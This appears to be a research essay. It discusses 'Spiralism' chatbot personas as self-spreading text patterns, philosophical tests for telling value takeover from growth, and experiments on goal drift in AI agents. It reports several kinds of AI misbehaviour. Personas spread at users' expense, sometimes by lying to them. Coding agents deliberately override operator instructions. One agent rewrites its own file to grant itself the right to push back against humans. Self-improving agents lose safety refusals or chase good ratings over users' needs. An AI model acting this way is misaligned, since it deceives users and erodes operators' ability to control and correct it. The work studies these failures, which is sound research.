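Raymond Douglas argues in *Persona Parasitology* (2026) that if something is spreading here, the *replicator*, or the thing being copied, is the text pattern rather than the persona. A persona's intentions therefore reveal little about the pattern's effects. A persona may sincerely want friendship and peaceful coexistence while the pattern behind it spreads at the user's expense. The pattern might even spread better because the persona is sincere. Douglas suggests that personas which appear to suffer, or really do, could have an advantage because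 they give users a reason to help.

His theory also predicts where harm should occur. A parasite gains by taking more from its host, but it loses if the host fails before passing it on. How much harm it can afford therefore depends on how it spreads:

| Route | What spreading requires of the user | Harm that selection would allow |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship | Staying well enough to keep coming back | Low; the user may even benefit |
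| Posting to other people | Functioning long enough to post | Higher |
| Entering the training data of later models | Uploading the text once | Highest of the routes that involve a user |
| Passing directly between AI systems | Nothing | No limit from selection, though harm need not follow |

Personas that get their users to post a lot should therefore turn out more harmful than those that stay in private conversations. Lopez's sample can't show whether this is true, because it misses the private relationships.

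Douglas makes four predictions:

1. **Distinct strains will appear.** Within about a year, some variants should specialise in long relationships and others in rapid spread, or in particular platforms and kinds of user. At a minimum, seeds should produce more seeds, and spores more spores.
2. **Features that help transmission will persist.** Personas should continue to seek continuity, spread seeds, form close pairs with users and argue for AI rights. Spirals and alchemical symbols should be easier to replace.
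3. **Countermeasures will provoke evasion.** If companies train models to avoid Spiral content or block it, subtler versions should emerge, perhaps within months.
4. **Harm will split towards the extremes.** There should be more nearly harmless cases and a continuing number of severe ones, with fewer in between. Douglas is especially unsure about this one, and he doesn't predict whether total harm will rise or fall.

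He thinks the first is the easiest to prove wrong. It would be evidence against strong selection if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026. If single personas commonly used several routes at once, that would count against the whole parasite comparison. He adds that with few users, the pattern may not go through enough generations to diverge.

### Have distinct strains appeared?

As of early October 2026, there seems to be no published evidence of distinct strains, but no study seems to have looked for them. TechRepublic, drawing on reporting by The Verge, describes similar language and themes across unrelated accounts and several companies' models, and mentions no specialised variants. That fits the uniform outcome better than the one Douglas predicted, but the evidence is weak because a short news overview could easily miss differences between strains.

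The loss of GPT-4o complicates the test. OpenAI withdrew the model in August 2025 but restored it for paying customers within days, after users protested (Fortune, 2026). When OpenAI announced the model's final retirement, only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing it each day, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models*. After the model was retired in February 2026, posts about Spiralism fell sharply, though Lopez said about half the accounts she had originally recorded were still active and devoted to the subject.

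One commenter on Douglas's essay thinks this points to a simpler explanation: vaguely spiritual text keeps a certain kind of user engaged, so training for engagement or approval would teach a model to produce it for those users. The commenter argues that seeds and secret codes are mostly incidental and that GPT-4o's training was the real cause. If so, retiring the model would end most new cases, and the commenter believes it did. The reported fall in posts is consistent with this, but it could also come from existing users posting less.

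Another result raises a problem for the replicator theory. TechRepublic reports that Lopez brought out Spiral-like behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Its training data ended in August 2024, months before the trend began, so the model can't have learned the behaviour from Spiralist posts. Perhaps many models already have this tendency and a seed merely triggers it. Commenters on both essays, and Douglas himself, compare this to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way while passing on very little information. If almost any mystical prompt produces much the same persona, selection has little heritable variation to work on, and distinct strains would be unlikely to emerge even over a long time.

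Douglas's replicator is the text, which people and chatbots rewrite each time they pass it on. This answers a separate objection, true of the models themselves, that AI systems don't evolve by natural selection because training produces their weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and computers copy those without errors.

### Misguided altruism

The users may have understandable reasons for what they do. In a comment on Lopez's essay, nostalgebraist suggests that they believe they are helping sentient beings in trouble. Anyone who believed that might post strange text on Reddit too. The belief is probably false, but acting on it would be misguided altruism, whereas a parasite's host typically doesn't volunteer. Nostalgebraist compares Lopez's approach to a study of Christianity that treats the Bible as an infectious text and never mentions what Christians believe. Such a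 study could not predict which texts will spread, because that depends on why people choose to pass them on.

Some evidence suggests that attachment of this kind can move people to act. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports on an analysis by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University, who examined 1,482 X posts made by 381 accounts over nine days in the campaign to save GPT-4o. She found that users mourned the model much as people mourn a dead friend. The study covered campaigners in general, however, and does not show that they shared the beliefs of Lopez's users.

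Lopez accepts that most of the users have ordinary motives such as altruism and curiosity, but she says this has no bearing on whether the personas are parasitic, since an infected ant might also feel happy and eager to share the feeling. She also thinks the personas planted an inflated sense of importance in their users. Another commenter objected that the chatbots more likely reinforced something already there, and the posts don't show which came first.

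Both readings can be right about how the text spreads, because a pattern that appeals to kindness can spread through kind people. They differ on whether anyone's values changed. A woman who has always cared about suffering, and who now believes that her chatbot suffers, has the same values as before and a new belief that is probably false. Her case is closer to deception than to takeover, and learning the truth should return her to how she acted before. Lopez reports that this happened to some users, most often after the AI told them too blatant a lie. The accounts still devoted to the subject almost a year later are more likely to include people whose values changed, but their posts would look much the same if those people had kept their old values and still held the belief.

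## Telling takeover from growth

People often change their values, and usually nobody should try to stop them. Someone who falls in love, loses an argument or has a good teacher may come to care about things that didn't matter to her before. A monitor that treated every large change as a takeover would often be wrong.

Slowness doesn't distinguish takeover from growth, because growth is gradual too. In *Aspiration*, a review of a book about how people acquire values, Thomason notes that people change in fits and starts as they become parents. They imagine parenthood, read about it and watch other people's children. Selection doesn't distinguish takeover from growth either. A music department that keeps the teachers whose students go on to take more music is selecting for a change in its students' values, and few people would object.

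### Three cases and five tests

A student takes a music course because it fits her timetable, though she finds classical music dull. The teacher is patient and funny, and plays the same quartet until she can pick out the viola part. Two years later she goes to concerts most weeks and practises before breakfast.

A lonely man who has just moved to a new city accepts a free dinner from a religious group. The members are warm to him, especially when he agrees with them. They fill his evenings and warn him about friends who wouldn't understand. Within a year he has given them his savings and no longer misses anyone outside the group.

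An AI coding agent reads its standing instructions from a file at the start of each session and may edit that file. Its operator wrote there that the software should be convenient to use. The agent adds a lesson or tidies a sentence after each job, and after two hundred small edits the file puts security above convenience in every case.

Most people would call the student's change growth and the recruit's change a takeover. The agent's case is unclear, because the new file could be better than the old one. A good test would agree with most people about the student and the recruit, and help assess the agent's case.

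| A change is acceptable if... | Student | Recruit | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| the earlier self would approve | Probably fails | Fails | Fails, if the original instructions decide |
| the later self approves | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| higher-order desires endorse it | Passes, once it is complete | Passes | Passes, if the agent can edit those too |
| its history was free of manipulation | Passes | Fails | Unclear |
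| it would have happened without the influence | Fails | Fails | Depends on a rerun |

Only the fourth test distinguishes the student from the recruit, and it relies on the term "manipulation", which is hard to define.

### A veto for the earlier self

One test for takeover is whether the host would have rejected the outcome if it had seen it at the start, but a host might also reject growth. The recruit would have left on the first evening if he had seen what he would be doing a year later, and the student might have dropped her course if she had seen herself practising scales at six in the morning. The agent is the only host on which somebody can actually run this test, by giving the original file to a fresh copy of the model and asking it about the new one. The question has to cover the whole change, because the agent accepted every edit along the way. Even then, the operator's opinion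 probably matters more than the copy's.

Derek Parfit made a strong case for listening to the earlier self with a story in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) and *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist, and that the man asking is only his "corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

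Normally someone who has been promised something can release the person who promised it, whatever the promise was. Parfit compares this to a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to ignore any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. An exception is when something clouds a person's judgement, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he asked a friend to keep from him. But the Russian is clear-headed when he asks, so his wife can think she is still bound only if she believes she made her promise to somebody else, the young man she married, whom her husband has since replaced.

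Parfit finds this way of thinking natural. He holds that a person's survival over time consists of connections such as memory, character and intention, and that these can be stronger or weaker, like the connections between one period of a nation's history and the next. He claims that this view makes the wife's conclusion more plausible, but not that anyone who accepts the view must agree with her.

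The story is less useful to a monitor than it seems. Checking for clouded judgement would catch an exhausted or drugged recruit, but a host can be lucid after a takeover. The wife's reasoning also doesn't depend on the young man being right. Suppose he had been a hard-hearted landowner who feared going soft, and had made her promise to block any gift to the peasants. By the same reasoning, she would have to refuse him when he became generous.

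Some philosophers give the later self more protection. *How should we treat our future selves?* argues that a future self has a "right to an open present", meaning a claim to live by her own principles, and that the present self must not destroy the conditions for pursuing any principles at all. The Russian's document seems to violate that right. The duty to preserve those conditions may be more useful to a monitor, because it doesn't depend on which values are correct. For example, a recruit who has given up his money and friends has fewer means of acting on any principles he might come to hold.

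Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* treats someone who adopts a child as a collective of at least two selves, who may rank parenthood and childlessness in opposite orders. Richard Pettigrew's compromise, as Tomašev and colleagues summarise it, is to choose by a weighted combination of the values of past, present and future selves. But a successful takeover produces future selves who approve of it, so this method can't help until someone decides how much weight those selves deserve.

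### Growth that the earlier self can't judge

The earlier self, who would hold the veto, also knows least about the new value. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, uses *aspiration* to mean the work of acquiring a value one doesn't yet have. She starts from a puzzle adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the student's love of music follows from values she already held, she has worked out their implications but created nothing new. If it doesn't, nothing in her earlier self could have rationally led her to it, and the change seems to be something that happened to her.

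Callard answers that the standards of the person the student is trying to become determine whether her efforts succeed, rather than her earlier values, as is usually assumed. Her grasp of that later person is poor but improving. On this account the first-week student is a bad judge, since she can't yet hear what is good about the quartet.

Tomašev and colleagues draw on L. A. Paul's related argument that some experiences change people in ways they can't assess beforehand. An assistant that anchors a user to her current values may keep her from having such experiences.

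The recruit could describe himself in the same terms, as someone reaching for a better self that he doesn't yet understand. Callard does exclude some changes, because aspiration takes effort. An aspirant struggles to stay interested, keeps trying to get it right and always wants to be further along than she is. Teachers and lovers can help her, but they can't do the work for her. Callard contrasts this with acquiring a value as one might acquire an ulcer or an inheritance.

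Like an ulcer, gradual takeover often develops without the host intending it. A woman whose chatbot has shifted her politics over a year didn't set out to change them and may not know they have changed. Asking whether the host knew about the change and was trying to bring it about can therefore help distinguish takeover from growth, but it will miss some takeovers, because recruits to demanding groups often work hard at changing themselves.

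*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, argues that her aspirants have only an intellectual respect for their pursuits and no desire to engage in them. If real students usually begin with some liking for the music, the earlier self knows a little about what it is judging, and its objections deserve some weight but should not be decisive.

### Approval after the fact

The second test, the later self's approval, is the easiest to pass, because anything that changes the standards a host judges by can also change how it judges the change. The student and the recruit are both grateful, and an agent that judges by its revised file will find the revisions sensible. Callard's argument doesn't remove this problem, since she gives authority to the self a person is working towards, not to whatever self the person ends up with.

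Harry Frankfurt's work suggests a more demanding test. He distinguishes wanting something from wanting to want it, which he calls a *higher-order desire*. Callard describes Frankfurt's two drug addicts, one who rejects his impulse to take the drug and one who approves of it. By this test, a change is acceptable if the host wants the desires it now has. The change in a man who hates that he opens a chatbot at three every morning would fail, and that seems right.

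But the recruit would pass the test. He wants to want what the group wants, and he is ashamed when he slips. The test detects a takeover only until the higher-order desires have changed too. The same goes for the agent. Its operator could add a line about how to revise the other lines, but the agent can revise that line as well. If the operator keeps the line where the agent can't edit it, the line will stay unchanged, but then the operator's judgement determines which revisions are acceptable and the agent's endorsement is irrelevant.

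The test also works badly during growth. Halfway through her course, the student neither fully identifies with her new interest nor rejects it, and Callard thinks this conflict is normal for an aspirant.

The student also cannot settle the matter by examining her values one at a time. Suppose she has just three. If she asks whether the first is worthwhile, her answer is biased because she already values it. If she asks what someone with only the other two should think, the answer is about someone else. She can check whether the three fit together, but as Callard points out, concluding that she ought to value something is different from valuing it.

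### The history of the change

Other philosophers look at how a person came to have her values. Christman, in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, describes a common view of liberty that considers only restraints on a person's actions and treats the person herself as fixed. On that view, a recruit who may walk out at any time is free. Christman also requires, roughly, that the person would not have resisted the process that formed her desires if she had paid attention to it and been able to think clearly about it. He puts no limit on what the desires are for, and accepts that people can autonomously form even evil or slavish ones.

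According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Alfred Mele argues that an autonomous agent must be able to reflect critically on her desires and change them as a result. Brainwashing is the clearest violation of this condition. *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, Christman's survey of work on autonomy, says that brainwashing interferes with a person's ability to evaluate her desires and choices.

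This approach gives the expected answers in the two human cases. The student could watch recordings of every lesson and find little to object to. The recruit would probably have stopped coming if he had learned on the second evening that the members were warm to him only to the extent that he agreed with them. The approach also doesn't require people to invent their own values. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* points out that nobody would be autonomous by that standard.

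The entry adds that a full theory must specify which kinds of influence undermine autonomy, which is the difficult part. The teacher chose which pieces to play and praised the student when she heard something in them, much as the group chose which texts to read and praised the recruit when he agreed. Anyone who already regards the group as harmful will call its praise manipulation. Without an independent list of forbidden methods, the test partly relies on the judgement it was supposed to provide.

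When values change in small steps, a host may keep its ability to reflect throughout but apply standards that have already shifted. The recruit might now watch the recordings of his first dinners and see loving discipline. To get a useful answer from him, we have to decide whether to consult his earlier or his present self, which brings back the conflict between the two.

An agent's history is much easier to inspect, because the operator can log every edit and everything the model read before making it. But an agent reflects by running the same model over much the same text, so anyone who alters the text may alter the reflection too. It isn't obvious which alterations bypass the agent's judgement and which just give it new information.

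### What would have happened anyway

The last test compares the host with how it would have turned out without the influence. Carroll and colleagues use a similar comparison to define influence, but they don't claim that it shows which influence is wrong. As a test of acceptability it is far too strict, because it would reject the teacher's influence on the student, who would never have come to love music without it. It can also be too lenient. If another group would have recruited the same man that winter, the test would accept his recruitment because he would have changed anyway, even though he would be no better off.

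The comparison also treats undisturbed change as a standard, although people left to themselves can become bitter or narrow-minded. Its advantage is that an operator can run it on an agent by restoring the original file, removing the suspect material and repeating the same jobs several times. If the file still ends up favouring security every time, that material was probably not the cause. The test can help show whether the material caused the change, but not whether the new file is better.

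### One structure, two stories

Carroll and colleagues have a precise term for situations in which the selves disagree. Take each evaluative state θ that the person could reach, and let R_θ score every step, whatever state she is actually in. For each θ, some set of policies earns the highest expected total. The problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy belongs to all of these sets:

there is no π such that, for every θ in Θ, π maximises E[R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …]

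If one policy is best by every θ, the designer can use it without deciding which self counts. The case of Bob and the conspiracy theories is ambiguous because no policy is best by both selves' values. Natural Bob's best policy is always to do nothing, while influenced Bob's is always to show him the theories.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI trainer nudges a tired woman, Diana, off the couch. Her problem is the same as Bob's except for the names of the states and actions. When tired, Diana wants the system to leave her alone, as natural Bob does. Once energised, she wants it to intervene, as influenced Bob does, even at times when she will be tired and won't want a nudge.

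Suppose the right thing to do is to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. A system faces one of these two problems at random, and a general rule is meant to pick the best policy using only the states, actions, transitions and scores. These are the same in both problems, so the rule must give the same answer for both, and one of the answers will be wrong. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the correct behaviour, even if there is exactly one, may be impossible to identify from this structure. They add that Diana's case isn't clear-cut either, since she may have every right to be left alone.

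The model leaves out that the conspiracy theories are presumably false and that exercise is good for Diana, and including those facts would distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues grant that the result depends partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that designers could ever collect everything relevant and express it as rewards, especially for a social media feed that affects people's hobbies, travel plans and politics all at once.

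The argument is convincing about scores, so a monitor can't tell whether a change was welcome just from how highly someone rated things before and after it. The monitor also needs other facts, such as whether the person's new beliefs are true, how the person came to hold them and who gains from the change.

### Eight notions of alignment

Even if no formula can be right in every case, one might be wrong less often than the others. Carroll and colleagues compare eight formulas, which differ in whose values they use to score the system's actions. The table applies them to Bob, who starts in his natural state, and to the man who longs to be a poet but will hate being one.

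| Notion | Values that score each step | Best policy for Bob | Best policy for the would-be poet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at that step | Influence, from three steps up | Do nothing |
| Final reward | Those held at the end | Influence, even over one step | Influence until the last step |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Do nothing | Influence |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have held by then had the system done nothing | Do nothing | Influence |
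| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at that step, but the system may not alter how values develop | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, looking one step ahead | Do nothing | Influence |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | All reachable sets, each with a veto | Do nothing | Do nothing |

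Six of the eight can permit bad influence. Final reward is the most permissive, because it gives no weight to any objection the person raised before changing. Under initial reward, only the person's earlier values count, which risks locking them in.

Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid freezing people at their starting point by following the values they would have developed by themselves. But the poet would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the system still pushes him. Myopic reward leaves natural Bob alone, but once something else has made him a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one. Privileged reward works if the designer picks the right values, but picking them is the original problem. Even if the designer does, the system can move the person away from those values, as happens if the designer privileges the poet's ambition.

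The other two avoid these failures mainly by doing very little. Constrained real-time reward requires the person's values to develop exactly as they would have if the system did nothing. A music teacher who followed this rule couldn't get anyone to like music. In most of the paper's examples, the rule allows only inaction.

The paper's own proposal is ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*. A policy has this property if every reachable evaluative state scores it at least as highly as doing nothing. From the policies that qualify, the system picks one that can't be improved for any state without making it worse for another. This allows influence that all of a person's possible selves would welcome, which none of the other seven notions guarantees. But a single dissenting self can rule out every policy except inaction. If the first-week student would rather have no lesson,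 the teacher must not teach. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when only inaction qualifies, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

Even a requirement of unanimous approval can let through something doubtful. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can make him more anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. Under ParetoUD, the assistant should do this, but they class the result as hard to assess.

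None of the eight looks at how the person was influenced, although the history test was the only one to separate the student from the recruit. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people in their framework can score actions and results, but can't directly score the move from one set of values to another. They suggest adding *meta-preferences* about such moves, which would let Charlie say he is willing to drink more water but doesn't want anyone to scare him into it.

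### Flagging change without judging it

Each of the eight notions has to pick out a best action, but a monitor only has to report that a host has changed. A reviewer can then judge whether the change is bad. Such a monitor could measure the size of a change but not its direction, which would make it harder for whoever runs it to single out opinions they dislike.

The reviewer can still use the five tests as questions. In the agent's case, the monitor could hold back the edited file and show the operator the old and new versions side by side, with a fresh copy's opinion, the log of edits and the results of a rerun. The operator might well keep the new file. The recruit would tell the reviewer that he is happy, and the reviewer would also learn that he has lost touch with everyone who knew him before. The student would also say she is happy, but she still sees her old friends and can explain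 what she hears in the music.

With this approach, the monitor will flag the student too. The review is at best a nuisance for her, and it could do harm if the reviewer were a parent who wanted her to study law. Pressure to return to an old record would be another kind of lock-in. The monitor should therefore not be able to reverse anything by itself, and the question of who may authorise a reversal needs a separate answer.

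People can also say in advance which changes they want to be asked about. The Russian could have made a milder request, asking his wife to read him the young man's reasons before she signed anything, and then to wait a month. He would have kept the right to change his mind, and she would have heard whether he had an answer to those reasons or had merely stopped caring about them.

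## Measured drift in AI agents

Experiments that rerun an AI agent under altered conditions have found changes in the agent's context, the files it keeps between tasks, and the weights of its underlying model. A change in the context usually ends with the task, while a change in the weights affects everything the model does afterwards.

An agent's behaviour can change while its values stay the same, because it may have lost track of an instruction. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes one form of this, called *state drift*, in which the agent acts on an outdated fact or rule even though the current version is in its context. Even this narrow failure is hard to identify. When two AI judges from different model families classified the same failures, their agreement was only 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even a real change of values is a takeover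 only if an optimising process drove it.

### A fund manager under pressure

Arike and colleagues put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The operator's instructions gave the agent one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each simulated quarter, the agent received new prices and bought or sold shares. No shares served both goals. Messages then pushed the agent towards the other goal without directly telling it to switch. They included news of more successful competitors, emails from unhappy stakeholders and, once the agent had strayed, articles praising its new direction.

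The researchers compared each run with a baseline run that had no such messages. For both runs they calculated φ, the money the agent put into shares that fitted its goal, divided by the money it had available. The drift score is

φ(baseline) − φ(test), or 0 if the result is negative.

An agent that invests 80 per cent of its budget correctly in the baseline and 60 per cent under pressure scores 0.2. A separate score for drift through inaction measures how many unsuitable shares the agent fails to sell.

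The four models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, are all old now. When the instructions stated the goal only briefly, agents told to pursue profit had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 after 30 steps of pressure, and agents told to cut emissions had scores of 0.25 to 0.37. Telling agents that the stated goal was their only goal, and that they should ignore the other, removed nearly all of the drift.

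In a harder version, the agent had instructions to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for wrong investments in all 240 runs. Even after a profit phase of 64 steps, or more than 90,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), it left only a few unsuitable shares unsold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of 16 steps, without any pressure. In general, the agents drifted more by failing to sell old shares than by buying the wrong new ones.

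Arike and colleagues ran two further experiments to find the cause. In one, they replaced the profit phase with one token repeated to the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction doesn't explain it. In the other, they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these strings, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier actions. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

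An agent can get a high drift score without having adopted another goal. For example, an agent that copies random strings can't use its trading tools, so it gets the maximum score. But GPT-4o mini usually named the wrong goal when asked at the end of the hardest runs, which is harder to explain as a slip.

No optimising process drove these changes, because the messages were drawn at random from a fixed collection, regardless of which ones worked. While designing the test, though, the researchers noticed that emails appealing to the agent's helpfulness worked better than blunt demands.

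### Taking over another agent's record

Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare later models, because it was already too easy for the best one. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found a way to make it harder. They tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Their score depends only on what the agent holds at a given moment:

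drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable investments − unsuitable investments) / total budget

The score is 0 when all the agent's money is in the right shares and 1 when all of it is in the wrong shares. Unlike the earlier score, this one returns to 0 if the agent corrects itself.

All of these models showed zero or near-zero drift through 30 steps of pressure when told to pursue profit. The researchers then gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3 and the non-reasoning Gemini continued the drift and generally increased it. Gemini and Claude with reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it, and only the two GPT-5 models recovered consistently. When the record also included 32 steps spent on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift.

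In that last version, most of the other models put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required the agent to use its whole budget. But the agent still seems to use its goal to choose new shares. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the instructions explicitly included the shares it already held in the budget.

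In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the instructions after 15 steps without announcing it. Qwen3 and the non-reasoning Claude consistently kept the old goal, while the other models switched. The two that kept the old goal may have overlooked the change or followed their earlier behaviour despite registering it, and the results don't show which.

The drift in the pressure test also comes from a single GPT-4o mini run, with ten continuations for each model. It was weaker in a second setting, where the agent was told to put insured patients first in an emergency-room queue while messages and patient deaths pushed it to put the sickest first. Most models recovered after inheriting a drifted record in this setting, and only Qwen3 kept much of the drift in the pressure version. The score measures departure from an instruction, even a bad one, and most people would probably prefer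 an agent that drifted in this test.

### Instructions that conflict with trained values

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* tested what happens when an instruction opposes a value that training has taught a model to favour, whereas the trading agents had no obvious reason to favour either goal. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 each worked through 12 coding tasks, in ten runs per experiment. An instruction file told the agent to favour one value over another, such as speed over security, and in some runs comments in the code argued for the opposite. The researchers also ran each experiment with the two values swapped. An automatic text search checked whether the agent had obeyed, for instance by looking for the command that repeats a security check.

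When the instructions favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini broke the instruction in none of its runs at first and in all of them by the ninth task. It followed an instruction to keep user records identifiable when there were no comments, but almost never when comments argued for privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke instructions without comments, but it also broke them when comments argued for privacy. Neither model drifted much in the opposite direction, but Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes did. When comments argued for more useful data, it sometimes exported records without anonymising them, against its instructions, and told the user so.

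To separate deliberate violations from mistakes, the researchers had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, look for violations that the agent had explicitly planned. It found that GPT-5 mini was planning its security violations in every run by the ninth task, so the agent still knew the instruction and overrode it. In a different experiment, the researchers told agents to write passwords directly into the code for convenience. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke this rule more often as the tasks went on, even without any comments. Gemini 3 Flash did not find matching plans, so they may just have been failing to follow the rule.

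The planned violations don't require any change in GPT-5 mini's values. It probably favoured security from the start, and the comments gave it more and more reasons to act on that preference. This is close to the reverse of a takeover, because the model acted on values already established in training over a newer instruction. The comments also came from a prepared set and did not adapt to the agent. But as the paper points out, someone with access to a company's code could exploit the same weakness by inventing security concerns.

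### Agents that edit their own instructions

Some agents can edit the files that hold their standing instructions. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code gives the model its instruction file with a notice that the contents override any default behaviour. OpenAI's Codex CLI also labels its file as instructions. An agent that edits such a file is therefore changing the instructions that its future sessions will receive.

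Jeong (2026), in *Model Medicine*, describes an agent on the OpenClaw platform whose personality and rules were stored in a file called SOUL.md. The file changed 14 times over 30 days, and the agent made 12 of those changes itself. It deleted the phrase "eager to please" from its description, gave itself the right to push back against human instructions and rewrote its rules on compliance. When it compared the versions, it reportedly said it didn't know whether this was growth or drift. Jeong cites no source for the account, provides no measure of the agent's behaviour before and after the edits, and gives no sign that anything was selecting for them.

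Self-editing on this scale may be unusual. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) placed 25 characters, all played by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where they needed water to survive. Each character had a fixed original profile and a copy that it could revise only after gathering enough memories it considered important. In three runs of 40 steps, 8 of 75 characters revised their copies. Five of 25 did so with the lowest threshold for revision, and one of 25 did with the highest.

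In longer pilot runs, the characters added 111 moral rules to their profiles, 27 of which warned against self-deception. One character wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Ng and colleagues caution that such edits do not show a lasting change in values or a change in behaviour. In the prompt, each character saw both profiles side by side and was asked whether it had changed, which may have encouraged it to say yes. Counting edits can also mislead, because in one pilot run the ruthless characters gained a net nine rules but only one of these protected other people.

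It is also unclear how much such a file controls. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) ran five agents in a simulated world for 30 hours without a SOUL.md and with a much shorter set of instructions. They took up about the same range of activities as agents that had the file. The test was coarse, since it used only five agents and compared only their activities, and it could miss changes in how an agent treats people or weighs risks.

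A restored file may also fail to restore the agent. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, started with an agent whose self-description called for careful reasoning, and replaced this with a description that called for quick, decisive answers. The agent then dealt with users who preferred speed and confidence, and saved some of these exchanges to memory. Finally, Tallam put the original description back but left the memories in place. A second model scored the answers to five risky tasks, such as whether to install a security update with incomplete information:

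| Self-description | Saved memories | Decisiveness | Fit with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Kept | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit raised decisiveness by 5.0 points, and 3.4 of these (68 per cent) remained after the restoration. Tallam concludes that the memories carried the change. But the experiment had no condition in which the agent gathered memories under its original description, so we can't tell whether the agent had kept its edited character or was just remembering that its users liked quick answers. The experimenter also wrote the edit, so we can learn little from the result about how an agent would change on its own.

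### Agents that learn from their own successes

A *self-evolving agent* improves itself by saving lessons, writing new tools, changing how it works or retraining its own model. This is an optimising process, because the agent keeps whatever helped it succeed. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether this process makes the agent less safe even when nobody is attacking it.

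One of their agents used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large coding model, and spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and summarising what had worked. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. It had refused 99.4 per cent of the requests before this process, and it refused 54.4 per cent with its own summaries in the context. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

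The weights were the same in both tests, so deleting the lessons would restore the agent's original behaviour. The lessons may have changed what the agent was willing to do, or a context full of coding advice may have made it treat every request as a coding problem. Selection explains why the agent kept the lessons, but the drop in refusals could be a side effect that didn't help the agent with its ordinary work.

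Another experiment, which comes closer to takeover, gave agents records of past actions and the feedback on them in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In an illustrative case, a service agent learns that refunds go with good ratings and begins to offer them to customers who haven't asked. In a medical case, an agent whose records showed praise for reassuring patients told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Across 40 cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often chose what had scored well before over what the user or the business needed. Some did so in more than 60 per cent of cases.

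In the refund case, the agent shifts towards favouring whatever earns good ratings, and the ratings determine which experiences look worth repeating. But the researchers wrote the records for the main test by hand, so the misleading pattern was there from the start. They report similar results when the agents built up their own records over simulated conversations, though with too few cases for firm statistics. The agent's goal may also still be to serve the business, with a false conclusion about how to do it, in which case a correction might be enough.

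*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a general form of this problem, in which a harmless lesson becomes unsafe when an agent applies it outside the conditions where it was valid. *SEABench* (2026) gives the same personal-assistant tasks to an agent that updates itself and one that doesn't, to test whether self-improvement caused a particular failure. In one example, the updated agent revealed access details it had no need to share, while the agent that hadn't updated kept them private.

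Small losses could add up over many rounds of self-improvement. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that an agent that loses 1 per cent of its compliance with safety rules per generation will have lost about 40 per cent after 50 generations, since 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.605. The calculation assumes that every generation loses compliance and none recovers it. The survey also argues that selection will favour such losses, because safety takes effort and the scores usually reward only capability.

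A shorter experiment in *DoppelVet* (2026) suggests that some agents do recover. Agents rewrote their own programs for ten generations without monitoring or any way to undo a change. The agent adopted a harmful update in 47.41 per cent of runs. Its safety got worse at some point in 30.39 per cent of runs, but was still worse at the final generation in only 7.76 per cent. These figures don't look like a steady decline, though ten generations may be too few for lasting damage to build up.

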